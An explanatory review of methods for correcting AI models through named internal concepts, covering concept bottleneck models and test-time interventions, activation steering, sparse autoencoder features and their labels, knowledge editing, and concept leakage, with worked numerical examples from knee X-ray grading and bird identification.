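# Correcting AI models by changing their human-readable internal concepts

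## What it means to correct a model through its internal concepts

Some methods for repairing an AI model change parts of the model that people can name. For example, a person finds what represents "bone spur" in an image classifier, or a tower's location in a language model, and changes it, which changes the model's answer. In this literature, a *concept* is anything a person can name that a model represents internally, such as a wing colour or deception. An *intervention* is any deliberate change to a model's internals meant to change its behaviour. People who work with named concepts hope to get a short account of what changed, which ordinary retraining doesn't provide.

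### One mistake and three places to fix it

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studies models that grade knee X-rays for osteoarthritis on a four-step scale. Radiologists base the grade on signs such as a narrowed joint space, calcification and bone spurs (small outgrowths of bone). Suppose a model grades a knee as nearly healthy because it missed a bone spur that the radiologist can see in the same image. She could cross out the grade, but that would leave out what she knows about why it is wrong. She, or an engineer working with her, could add that information to the model in one of three places.

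If the model computes an explicit score for "bone spur" before it computes the grade, she can change that score from absent to present, and the rest of the model then recomputes the grade. Only models built for the purpose have such scores. The best-known kind is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from that list alone.

Most models have no such list. To grade a picture, they compute long rows of unnamed numbers, called activations, and some pattern in those numbers may represent bone spurs. Someone who finds that pattern can add more of it while the model processes the picture. With language models, people call this steering.

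If the model instead misses spurs of this shape in every X-ray, the correction should change its weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same from one picture to the next. In language models, the most familiar change of this kind is the knowledge edit, which is meant to replace one stored fact.

How far a correction reaches depends on where it is made. Changing a concept's value corrects the model for one image only. The next patient with the same kind of spur gets the same wrong grade unless, as *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) proposes, the system stores each correction and reuses it on similar enough inputs. A change to the activations lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it. A change to the weights is permanent unless someone reverses it, and it acts on every later input that passes through those weights, including inputs nobody had in mind.

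### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. An *activation* is the list that one layer produces for one input. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate activation for each token at each layer.

Today's leading language models are mostly transformers, and in a transformer a layer adds to the list it receives instead of replacing it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing model internals, give the step for one layer, which looks like this if one leaves out some rescaling:

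x′ = x + A(x) + F(x + A(x))

Here x is the incoming activation and x′ is the outgoing activation. A is the attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and F is the feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The running total is called the *residual stream*. At any layer, it equals the encoded input plus everything earlier blocks have added (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Because the contributions add up, a block can influence any later block, not only the next one (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). Someone who wants to correct the model can therefore add a contribution to the sum or remove one, and the later layers will process the changed sum.

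### Why a concept might be a direction

An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A *direction* is a vector in that space that researchers take to represent one concept. The further the activation lies along it, the more of the concept they take to be present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of the Matterhorn, for which a layer's activation might lie far along the directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak" at once.

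The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. In language models of 2013, for example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", so the same step led from the male word to the female word in both pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence for and against the claim. Sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and the latitude of a place all behave like directions in the models that researchers tested. The activations for days of the week lie on a circle instead, which fits their repeating order. Some relations have a simple linear form only if the training text often mentioned the two things together, as it did with countries and their capitals but mostly did not with companies and their chief executives.

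Looking up a concept by its human name can fail even when the model holds the information under a different description, as one case from the survey shows. In 2023 researchers tried to read the state of the board from the activations of a small model trained on move records of the board game Othello. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that measure position along a learned direction. Probes that classified stones as black or white were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the categories were "my stone" and "your stone" instead.

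A successful probe shows that one can read a concept from an activation, but a correction works only if the model's later layers also use that concept to produce the answer. Lee and colleagues separate these two claims, which papers often treat as one. Only an intervention can establish the second. If nothing in the later layers depends on the direction for "bone spur", pushing the activation along it will not change the grade.

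### Many concepts in few dimensions

A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for at most 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably deals with far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is that the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a layer stores two concepts in a single number. One concept adds 1 when present and the other subtracts 1, so a positive result means only the first is present and a negative result means only the second is. If both are present, the sum is zero, the same as when neither is present. But if each concept appears independently in one input out of a hundred, both appear together in only one out of ten thousand, and the saving in space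 is worth the occasional error. Two dimensions can similarly hold three concepts, as directions 120 degrees apart. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first showed that small networks learn arrangements like these during training.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* that if at most k out of m concepts are active at once, a layer needs roughly k² log m dimensions for linear probes to read them all. A layer can therefore store a very large number of concepts, as long as only a few are active at once. Their analysis also separates the direction along which a model writes a concept from the direction along which a probe best reads it. These directions can differ, so the direction that best detects bone spurs may not be the right one to adjust when correcting the model.

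Because directions overlap, a correction that pushes along one also shifts the readings of its neighbours. A direction estimated from limited examples can also pick up whatever else those examples had in common, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out. If most of the X-rays with spurs came from older patients, the "bone spur" direction may be partly an "old patient" direction.

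### Sparse autoencoders, features and labels

Somebody with a stack of examples can estimate a concept's direction directly, for instance by averaging the activations with the concept, averaging those without it, and subtracting. That requires knowing in advance which concept to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does without the list. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

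activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N d_N

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f is how strongly that direction is active on the current input, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the gap between the activation and its reconstruction and the total size of the f's. The second penalty drives nearly all the f's to zero, which is what "sparse" refers to. The directions in the dictionary are called *features*, a word people also use for other directions or units they find inside a trained model.

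Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, using dictionaries of up to about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in both text and images, and others responded to deception, flattery of the user and bias. The dictionaries were far from complete. They left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

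Features come out of training without names. Since nobody can inspect millions of them by hand, a language model usually reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description, called the feature's *label*. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the usual way to score a label, which is to test how well a language model can use it to predict the feature's activity on other text. As the paper's title suggests, a feature that seems to represent coffee may also activate on unrelated words. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that one label may fit many features equally well, so even a good description may not identify the feature it was written for. *DECODE* (2026) explains another problem, called absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but fails to activate in some arbitrary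 cases, where another feature activates instead. Perhaps most sobering, Shi and colleagues found that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

A feature's label is a guess that somebody still has to test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes descriptions of what activates a feature from descriptions of what the feature does to the output. Correcting a model requires the second kind, but the common labelling procedure produces the first.

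### The steps of a correction

A correction follows the same steps wherever it happens. Someone notices an error, finds the concept responsible, changes it, and checks the result.

Noticing an error takes a person (or another system) who knows better than the model on that point, like the radiologist with the X-ray. Finding the concept behind the error is easy in a concept bottleneck model, where she can read down the list. In other models, she has to search for it. Ranking features by how strongly they are active takes little compute, but Zhang and colleagues warn that this gives only candidates, because a later layer may cancel a strong feature before it affects anything. Ranking also works badly for omissions. The model missed the spur because a feature that should have been active was not, so a ranking of active features won't include it.

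The more reliable way is to set a candidate to zero, or swap in its value from a different input, and see whether the answer changes. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this for the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". They scrambled the tower's name and then restored single activations to see which of them brought "Seattle" back. Each candidate requires a separate run of the model, so in practice people shorten the list with a ranking that takes little compute and test what remains.

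After the change comes the check, and a single look at the corrected answer is not enough for that.

### Four tests of a correction

Research on knowledge editing has developed three of the tests, under varying names. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) calls them reliability, generalizability and locality. These three apply equally well to X-rays. A fourth test concerns time.

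- *Does the fix work?* The model should now give the intended answer on the case that prompted the correction.
- *Does it carry over?* If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should say Paris however the question is worded. A lasting repair for the missed spur should also catch similar spurs in other knees.
- *Does it leave the rest alone?* Other towers should stay where they were, and knees without spurs should keep their grades. Any change that the person did not intend is a *side effect*.
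- *Does it last?* Developers often train a model further after somebody has corrected it, and the correction may not survive.

Passing one test is weak evidence that an edit will pass the others. Meng and colleagues found that earlier editing methods either failed to carry a change over to related prompts or altered facts that should have stayed the same. Researchers were slowest to apply the last test, which checks whether an edit survives further training. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited facts in several language models, trained the models further on unrelated tasks, and compared 254 configurations. The edits generally decayed substantially. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts in GPT-2 XL survived further training less well than facts the model had learned in its original training, which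 suggests that editing stores facts somewhat differently.

### What a named concept is supposed to add

Prompting (writing an instruction into the model's input) and fine-tuning (continuing its training on examples of the desired behaviour) are simpler ways to change what a model does. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for making two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, while SAE features were not competitive. The case for named concepts therefore has to rest on the record that a correction leaves behind, rather than on stronger control. If the record shows that "bone spur" was changed from absent to present, a second radiologist can see what her colleague changed and why, and can disagree with it. With a fine-tuned model, she would have to examine a set of training examples and a mass of altered weights.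 She could read a prompt, but it would not show what the model did with the instruction. However, the record is only as useful as the concept's name is accurate. If the feature labelled "bone spur" really tracks the patient's age, the record will seem clear and plausible but will misdescribe what was changed.

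## Overwriting a concept's value in a concept bottleneck model

In a concept bottleneck model, one network, g, predicts the list of concepts from the input x, and a second, f, computes the answer y from that list:

x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = f(ĉ)

The hats mark predictions, so ĉ is the model's list of concept values and c is the true list. Researchers use the term *test-time intervention* for overwriting an entry of ĉ and running f again, because this happens after training.

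Overwriting a concept works only if the answer depends on that concept. Koh and colleagues found that a network predicting the concepts and the answer side by side made fewer errors on bird photographs than any of their bottleneck models, but overwriting a concept in that network would not change its answer.

### A worked example

Suppose that f is the following formula for grading a knee, with numbers invented for illustration:

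grade = 0.8 · spur + 0.5 · narrowing + 0.2

For one X-ray, g gives 0.1 for "bone spur" and 0.9 for "joint space narrowing". The grade is 0.08 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.73. The radiologist can see a spur, so she sets the "bone spur" value to 1, which raises the grade to 0.8 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 1.45.

In a formula like this, a correction changes the answer by the concept's weight times the size of the mistake, here 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If she had instead confirmed the narrowing, raising it from 0.9 to 1, the grade would have gone up by only 0.05.

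Overwriting a concept's value changes the model's description of the knee, not the knee itself. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Reducing the swelling would then do nothing for the arthritis, but correcting the model's value for swelling could still make its arthritis grade more accurate, because swelling is good evidence of arthritis.

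### Three ways to train the two networks

Training requires examples labeled with both the concept values and the answer. Let L_C be the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the answer, each summed over the training examples. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

- *Independent.* Choose g to minimise L_C(g(x), c), and separately choose f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y). Here f learns from the true concept values.
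- *Sequential.* Train g in the same way, then choose f to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y). Here f learns from g's predictions, mistakes included.
- *Joint.* Train both at once to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c), where the number λ sets how much the concepts count.

As λ approaches zero, the joint scheme becomes ordinary training, and nothing makes the units in the middle layer match the concepts they are named after. With a very large λ, it approaches the sequential scheme.

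The choice of training scheme affects how well corrections work later. A radiologist enters true values, but f learned from true values only in the independent scheme. In the other two, it learned from g's uncertain predictions, such as 0.1 or 0.9. On the knee X-rays, the independent model had a slightly higher error than the others before any correction (0.435 against 0.418), but a lower error than both once all the concepts had their true values. The error of a joint model with λ = 0.01 instead rose slightly when it received the true concepts. Its concept layer no longer matched the concepts' names well, a problem related to leakage (information about the answer that a concept's value carries beyond its name).

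### The 2020 results

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts each, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it did on the birds, where the error rate in identifying species was 19.9 per cent for the joint model and 24 per cent for the independent one, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network.

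The researchers then corrected concepts in a fixed order, starting with those whose correction had helped most on a separate set of X-rays. Correcting two concepts cut the root mean square error (roughly the typical distance from the right grade) from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grade that runs from 0 to 3. For the birds, they corrected related attributes together, as if a person had answered a single question such as "what colour is the wing?" They chose the groups at random and had to correct several before accuracy rose much.

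These were *oracle interventions*, in which the correct values come from the dataset instead of from a radiologist or birdwatcher using the model. For the X-rays, this is a fairly realistic substitute, since most of the concept values came from a single radiologist's reading. Koh and colleagues took the result to suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said that careful human studies would be needed to show this.

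The corrected values for the bird images reveal much more about the right answer. The original attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", for example, every crow photograph got it. A corrected value therefore describes the species rather than the bird in the picture, and enough of these values together identify the species. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that correcting every concept reduced the bird error to zero. On SkinCon, a set of skin disease images, about 29 per cent of answers were still wrong after every concept was corrected.

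The majority vote can also make a truthful correction harmful. Most photographs of the black tern show black underparts, but some show white ones. Shin and colleagues found that the model tended to identify a white-bellied tern correctly only if its concept list recorded the belly as black, so entering the color shown in the photograph could make the answer wrong. Another common practice was to enter zero for any body part that was out of sight, even though a hidden wing can still be black. They tested this practice on photographs for which the model already had every concept right, so a correction should have changed nothing. The error rose with each correction, to more than seven times its starting level.

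### Choosing which concept to ask about

Nobody will check all 112 attributes, so the order of checking matters. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for scoring each concept and asking about the highest-scoring one first. The knee example shows how much the rules' rankings can differ. The table assumes that both the spur and the narrowing are present.

| Rule | Score | Spur (0.1) | Narrowing (0.9) |
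|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | how close the value is to 0.5 | tie | tie |
| Contribution | value × weight | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Expected change | average movement of the grade if someone checks | 0.144 | 0.09 |
| Actual mistake | distance from the true value | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Under the contribution rule, the radiologist checks the narrowing first, although the model's value for it is already nearly right. A concept that the model has missed contributes almost nothing to the grade, so this rule tends to overlook it. The expected-change rule treats the model's 0.1 as a one-in-ten chance that the spur is present. Entering 0 would move the grade by 0.08 and entering 1 would move it by 0.72, so the expected change is 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.144. (For classification, Shin and colleagues measure the change between two sets of class probabilities.) The last rule is the best guide, but it requires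 the true values in advance, so it is useful only as a benchmark.

On the bird images, starting with the most uncertain concepts halved the error after 12 corrections, while a random order needed 43. On the skin images, the expected-change rule did best, by a smaller margin. It requires running f about twice for each concept on the list, which takes negligible time compared with an expert's work. Sharing a budget of questions across a batch of images, so that hard cases got more, also worked better than giving each image the same number. All of these experiments again used an oracle.

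Using the model's uncertainty to decide which concepts to check first works poorly when the model is confident but wrong. If it confidently misses a bone spur, that concept will be among the last to be checked.

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, look at combinations of concepts instead. They train a small set of shallow decision trees to imitate f, using concepts that are either on or off. Each image follows one path through each tree, and each path involves at most three concepts. The method ranks the paths by how unevenly they raise and lower the scores of the possible answers, and directs the person to the top few. On the bird dataset, this ranking beat both a random order and a ranking based on a linear f. The trees are slightly less accurate than f (75.9 per cent against 79.8), but when they also replaced f, they were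 more accurate than it after three rounds of correction.

The tests on text come closer to real use, because those datasets had no concept labels and three PhD students wrote them for a small set of the model's errors. In one case, a restaurant review praised the food and service but asked for quieter music. The model predicted five stars instead of the reviewer's four because it put too much weight on "customer expectations", which the review never mentions. The tree ranking put that concept in its first group, and correcting the group fixed the rating. None of the other rankings led to a fix. On these texts, the linear ranking did worse than picking at random. The students supplied labels rather than working with the model under time pressure, so the results are evidence about the ranking but provide little evidence about how well people would correct the model in practice.

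### Letting one correction update the others

In a standard concept bottleneck model, correcting one concept doesn't change the values of the others. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a yellow warbler whose main colour the model has missed. When a person sets "primary colour: yellow" to present, a yellow crown should also become much more likely, but the model's value for the crown doesn't change, so the person has to correct that too.

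Their model works with logits, the scores that a network turns into probabilities. A logit of 0 means 50 per cent, and higher means more likely. For each image, g predicts an average logit μ for every concept, together with a table Σ of how the logits vary together. When a person corrects concept s, and its logit moves from μ_s to a new value η, the average logit of every other concept j moves by

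(Σ_js / Σ_ss) · (η − μ_s)

If the two concepts are unrelated, Σ_js is zero and nothing happens. If they usually occur together, j follows s.

Marking a concept "present" does not specify a logit, so the method must also set how far to move s itself. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the values seen in training. But if the model's own logit was already higher, confirming the concept would lower it, and here that would lower the related concepts too. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead move the logit in the right direction as far as possible within the model's own 99 per cent confidence region.

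In another example with invented numbers, the logits are −1 for "yellow body" and −0.5 for "yellow crown", both variances are 1, and the covariance is 0.8. The 99 per cent limit for a single concept is 2.58 standard deviations, so the correction raises the "yellow body" logit by 2.58. The "yellow crown" logit rises by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06, from −0.5 to 1.56. Its probability, calculated from the average logit, rises from about 38 per cent to about 83 per cent, although nobody has checked the crown.

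With oracle corrections, concept accuracy and species accuracy both rose faster than in the older models. The advantage was clearest after only a few corrections, the case that matters in practice. An earlier design that predicts the concepts one after another caught up only when nearly all of them had been corrected, and it took about 15 times as long to run. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) mentions another option, training an extra network to revise all the concept values after each correction.

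Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, objects that the 2024 method never uses the fact that the person supplied. The person says that the body is yellow, and the method converts this into one chosen logit and updates everything else from that number. Park's model assumes instead that each image belongs to one of several hidden types, each with a typical combination of concepts. Within a type the concepts are independent. A correction then only changes how likely each type is, by Bayes' rule:

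new weight of a type ∝ old weight × probability of the corrected value within that type

Suppose there are two types of bird, dark with weight 0.3 and pale with weight 0.7. A black crown and a black throat each have probability 0.9 in dark birds and 0.1 in pale ones. At first, the probability of a black throat is 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34. When someone confirms a black crown, the weight of "dark" rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79, and the probability of a black throat rises to about 0.74. The update is exact and takes one multiplication per type. Park reports that this method's corrections were the most effective on all four datasets tested, and that its accuracy on the birds before any correction was 72.4 per cent, compared with 69.9 per cent for the 2024 model.

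Both methods save work by guessing the values of concepts that the person did not check. For a bird with a yellow body and a black crown, the guess is wrong, so correcting one concept makes another less accurate. The record of the correction also gets longer, because it includes the value the person corrected and perhaps dozens that the model changed in response. Vandenhirtz and colleagues offer a version with one fixed table of relations between concepts for all images, which a person could inspect beforehand. On photographs, it did worse than the version that computes a new table for every image.

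### When the concept is not on the list

Correcting concept values cannot supply a concept that is missing from the model's list. When Shin and colleagues hid half of the relevant concepts in artificial data, about 13 per cent of answers were still wrong after they had corrected all the remaining concepts.

The usual remedy is to give f some extra unnamed numbers alongside the list. This improves accuracy, but the unnamed numbers may carry the same mistake as the concept the person has just fixed, and keep pushing f towards the old answer. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) extends the table Σ to cover the unnamed numbers, so that correcting "yellow body" also shifts the unnamed numbers that tend to go with it. Training also penalises answers that are still wrong after every named concept has been given its true value. The paper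 reports better accuracy, with corrections that still work, on the bird data with the list cut from 112 concepts to 22 and on animal photographs with the list cut from 85 to 9. This is probably the right way to keep a correction effective when the list is short, but part of what the correction changes is now unnamed, even though the model was built this way to have named concepts.

### Larger models in 2026

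The early models needed people to label every concept, but newer ones get both the concepts and the labels from other AI models, which allows much longer concept lists. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds on CLIP, which matches images with text. For ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images, a language model generated 4,751 concepts. One layer scores each concept for the image, another scores the same concepts for each class name, and the five best matches determine how well a class fits.

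The main correction adds a fixed amount to the value of every concept that the labels mark as present. This raised accuracy on ImageNet from 81.74 to 87.06 per cent. It fixed 41.08 per cent of the wrong answers and turned 2.67 per cent of the right answers wrong. For every 100 images, that is about 7.5 answers fixed and 2.2 made wrong.

How much the concept's value is changed matters a great deal. The table below gives the results per 100 images. One "step" is the 90th percentile of the positive concept values, which is high but not extreme.

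| Change to the concept values | Repaired | Broken | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 81.7 |
| Add half a step to concepts marked present | 7.5 | 2.2 | 87.1 |
| Add one step | 9.3 | 6.4 | 84.7 |
| Add two steps | 9.6 | 14.1 | 77.3 |
| Overwrite the whole list with 1s and 0s | 8.3 | 40.7 | 49.4 |

Stronger edits correct the predictions for a few more images but introduce errors in many more. The last row shows the operation from the knee example applied to every concept at once, which severely reduces the model's accuracy. Shi and colleagues point out that this operation discards how strongly each concept was present and treats any concept missing from the labels as absent. On the bird data, even the best setting introduced about one error for every two it corrected, raising accuracy from 76.46 to 83.16 per cent.

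The paper discusses these figures under the heading "Human Intervention", but they are oracle results, with labels from an object detector rather than a person. For the training images, Shi and colleagues ran the detector only on the concepts listed for each image's true class. If they produced the test labels the same way, only those concepts could get a boost, and the correction contains a strong hint about the answer. In one of their checks, they deleted every concept outside the true class's list, without using any information about which of the remaining concepts were in the picture. Accuracy rose from 81.91 to 86.46 per cent, which is most of the gain and suggests that the hint is strong. When they shuffled the labels among the concepts, the gain disappeared, so it matters which concepts get the boost. But shuffling destroys both the hint and the labels' meaning, so this test can't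 separate their effects.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to what a person might do. The model often answered "barbershop" when the right class was "barber chair". The researchers found that the concept "a customer" had a higher score for "barbershop" than for "barber chair", and traced this to the language model that had supplied the scores for training. Setting the two scores equal corrected the model's answer on five images out of 100 and made it wrong on two. The correction also applies to later images, because it changes the description of a class instead of the list of concepts for one image.

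*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of concepts with ordinary sentences. One model writes several captions for an image, a filter removes any class names, and a text classifier picks the class from the captions alone. A person can correct the model by editing the caption. Adding one phrase raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points on flowers, 13.0 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs of everyday things) and 13.8 on birds.

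These are oracle interventions, meaning that whoever adds the phrase must already know the image's true class. The added phrase is the one ranked highest for that class, whether or not it describes anything in the picture. Phrases are ranked by how much the classifier's score for the class drops when the phrase is missing. The test also covered only the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong in each dataset, where there was the most room to improve. Even with these advantages, accuracy on the bird photographs rose only from 41.7 to 55.5 per cent.

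## Why a right correction can give a wrong answer

Koh and colleagues corrected the concepts in the joint knee model with λ = 0.01 to their true values, but its grades became slightly less accurate. The problem was how the second network, f, had learned to use the concept values.

### How a true value can remove information

Suppose two bird species both have black wings and match on every other concept in the list. If g gave both species 0.9 for "black wings", f could not distinguish them. Joint training can solve this by lowering the value for the second species to 0.6. f then learns to predict the first species when the value is above 0.75 and the second when it is below. Both 0.6 and 0.9 round to "present", so by the usual measure g still predicts the concept perfectly.

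Now a person looks at a bird of the second species, agrees that its wings are black, and enters 1. That is above 0.75, so the model switches from the right species to the wrong one. The same happens if the person is correcting a real mistake, where g missed the black wings and gave them a value of 0.3.

This arrangement lowers the training loss. With the usual log loss, lowering a true concept's value from 0.9 to 0.6 adds ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, to the concept error, which λ = 0.01 reduces to 0.004. If f has to guess between two equally common species, its answer error is ln 2, or about 0.69, on every bird. Telling the species apart removes nearly all of that error, which is more than the added concept error even at λ = 1.

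*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells you about B. The model's value for a concept, ĉᵢ, leaks information about the answer y if I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y), where cᵢ is the true concept. It leaks information about another concept cⱼ if I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ). For the two black-winged species, the true concept gives no information about which bird is in the picture, but the model's value gives one bit.

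The first accounts date from 2021. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influence a prediction, and found that a network could predict a concept accurately while relying partly on features unrelated to it. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that graded values, such as probabilities, let f pick up information about other concepts or about the answer. In 2022 Havasi and colleagues tried two remedies, predicting the concepts one after another and adding an extra channel. They also showed that leakage can grow sharply when relevant concepts are missing from the list, which makes sense because the leaked information then improves f's predictions more.

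### Measuring leakage

Failed corrections can be used to measure leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines an intervention score as the difference in accuracy between two versions of f when both are given the true value of every concept. One version was trained on true concepts, and the other is the f inside the model under test. If the first gets 80 per cent of answers right and the second 65 per cent, the score is 15 points, and leakage accounts for the difference. A high score proves that there is leakage, but a low one doesn't rule it out, since f may not use the leaked information once it has the true values.

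Other measures use the concept values directly. The oracle impurity score measures how much extra information individual concepts contain, and the niche impurity score measures how much is spread across the whole list of concepts. Lower is better for both. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compare several designs on the bird photographs.

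### Rounding the values, or penalising what they carry

The most obvious remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before f receives it. Then 0.6 and 0.9 both become 1, and confirming the black wings changes nothing. But rounding reduces accuracy and helps less than one might expect. In Galliamov and colleagues' results for jointly trained models, it lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points and barely changed the oracle impurity score.

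| Joint model | Species identified correctly (%) | Oracle impurity score |
|---|---|---|
| Graded values | 70.8 | 4.69 |
| Rounded values | 65.0 | 4.31 |
| Graded values, with penalty | 72.7 | 2.01 |
| Rounded values, with penalty | 65.4 | 2.59 |

Rounding removes the gradations, but g can still mark an absent concept as present whenever that helps f. Models with rounded concepts reached high accuracy once the researchers had corrected most of the concepts. But accuracy rose slowly over the first few corrections, and few people would make more than that.

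The penalty in the table is the paper's own proposal. It is based on information bottleneck theory, which is about summarising an input by keeping what is useful for the task and discarding the rest. Training penalises the model for the information its concepts carry about the image, I(x; c), and rewards it for the information they carry about the answer, I(c; y). On the birds, the ordinary model with graded values became less accurate partway through a series of corrections, then recovered. With the penalty, accuracy rose with each group of concepts corrected, and the average over the whole series was 65.6 per cent, compared with 54.4 per cent without it.

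The penalty can't make up for a poor concept list. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the most informative half of the concepts, the oracle impurity score rose to 16.29 without the penalty and 13.26 with it. When they replaced 64 concepts with random ones, the penalised models responded slightly worse to corrections than the ordinary model.

The theory behind the penalty also doesn't yet explain why it works, though the improved correction curves are good evidence that it does. The penalty is meant to reduce the information the concepts carry about the image, yet in the paper's measurements the ordinary concept bottleneck models had compressed the image more than the penalised ones. And the method credits concepts for information about the answer, which seems to reward the kind of leakage that separated the two black-winged species.

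### Keeping the leak in a separate channel

Espinosa Zarlenga argues against trying to remove leakage at all. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete: the image contains information about the answer that no concept on the list captures. A model restricted to the list cannot use that information. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss by keeping only a random quarter of the bird concepts. The accuracy of an ordinary joint bottleneck model fell from 71.0 to 56.5 per cent. A hybrid model, in which f also receives some unnamed numbers computed from the image, fell only from 73.7 to 72.1 per cent.

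Such a channel can interfere with corrections, as the formula for grading knees shows. Suppose that g tends to miss bone spurs in one type of X-ray, giving 0.1 where the true value is 1, and that the model has learned to use an unnamed number to recognise this type and add the missing 0.72 to the grade. The model then gives the right grade, 1.45, although its spur value is wrong. When the radiologist corrects the spur value to 1, the grade rises to 2.17 because the model now adds the missing 0.72 twice.

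The remedy is to add the error that remains after a full correction to the training loss:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(true concepts, unnamed numbers), y)

This training penalizes a model that counts the spur twice, so the model comes to rely on the named concept again. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on bird identification, using a hybrid model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. Before any corrections, the hybrid identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, against 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model without the unnamed numbers. The hybrid also gained more from corrections, and it predicted the concepts about as accurately as the other model.

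Espinosa Zarlenga also checked which inputs f weighted most heavily for each species. Of the hybrid model's top five, 4.31 on average were also in the top five of the model without the channel. Two models without the channel, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45. A hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the model without the channel. The overlap of 4.31 is fairly strong evidence that the named concepts still mattered, although comparing the largest weights reveals little about the combined effect of 500 smaller ones.

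The argument that such leakage is benign depends on two conditions. The unnamed numbers should carry everything about the answer that the named concepts miss, and the information about each named concept should be in the value that a correction overwrites. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that a model can satisfy the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes, yet a true correction can still make its answers worse by any amount. Both conditions describe what the values contain, and neither limits what f outputs for a new combination of values. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

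### Correcting only some of the concepts

L_int is computed with every concept corrected, but a person will usually correct two or three. Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the bird data, trained three hybrid models on each set, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without L_int, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss. With L_int, correcting all 50 helped, but in 91.2 per cent of the orders the loss was still higher at some point than with no corrections.

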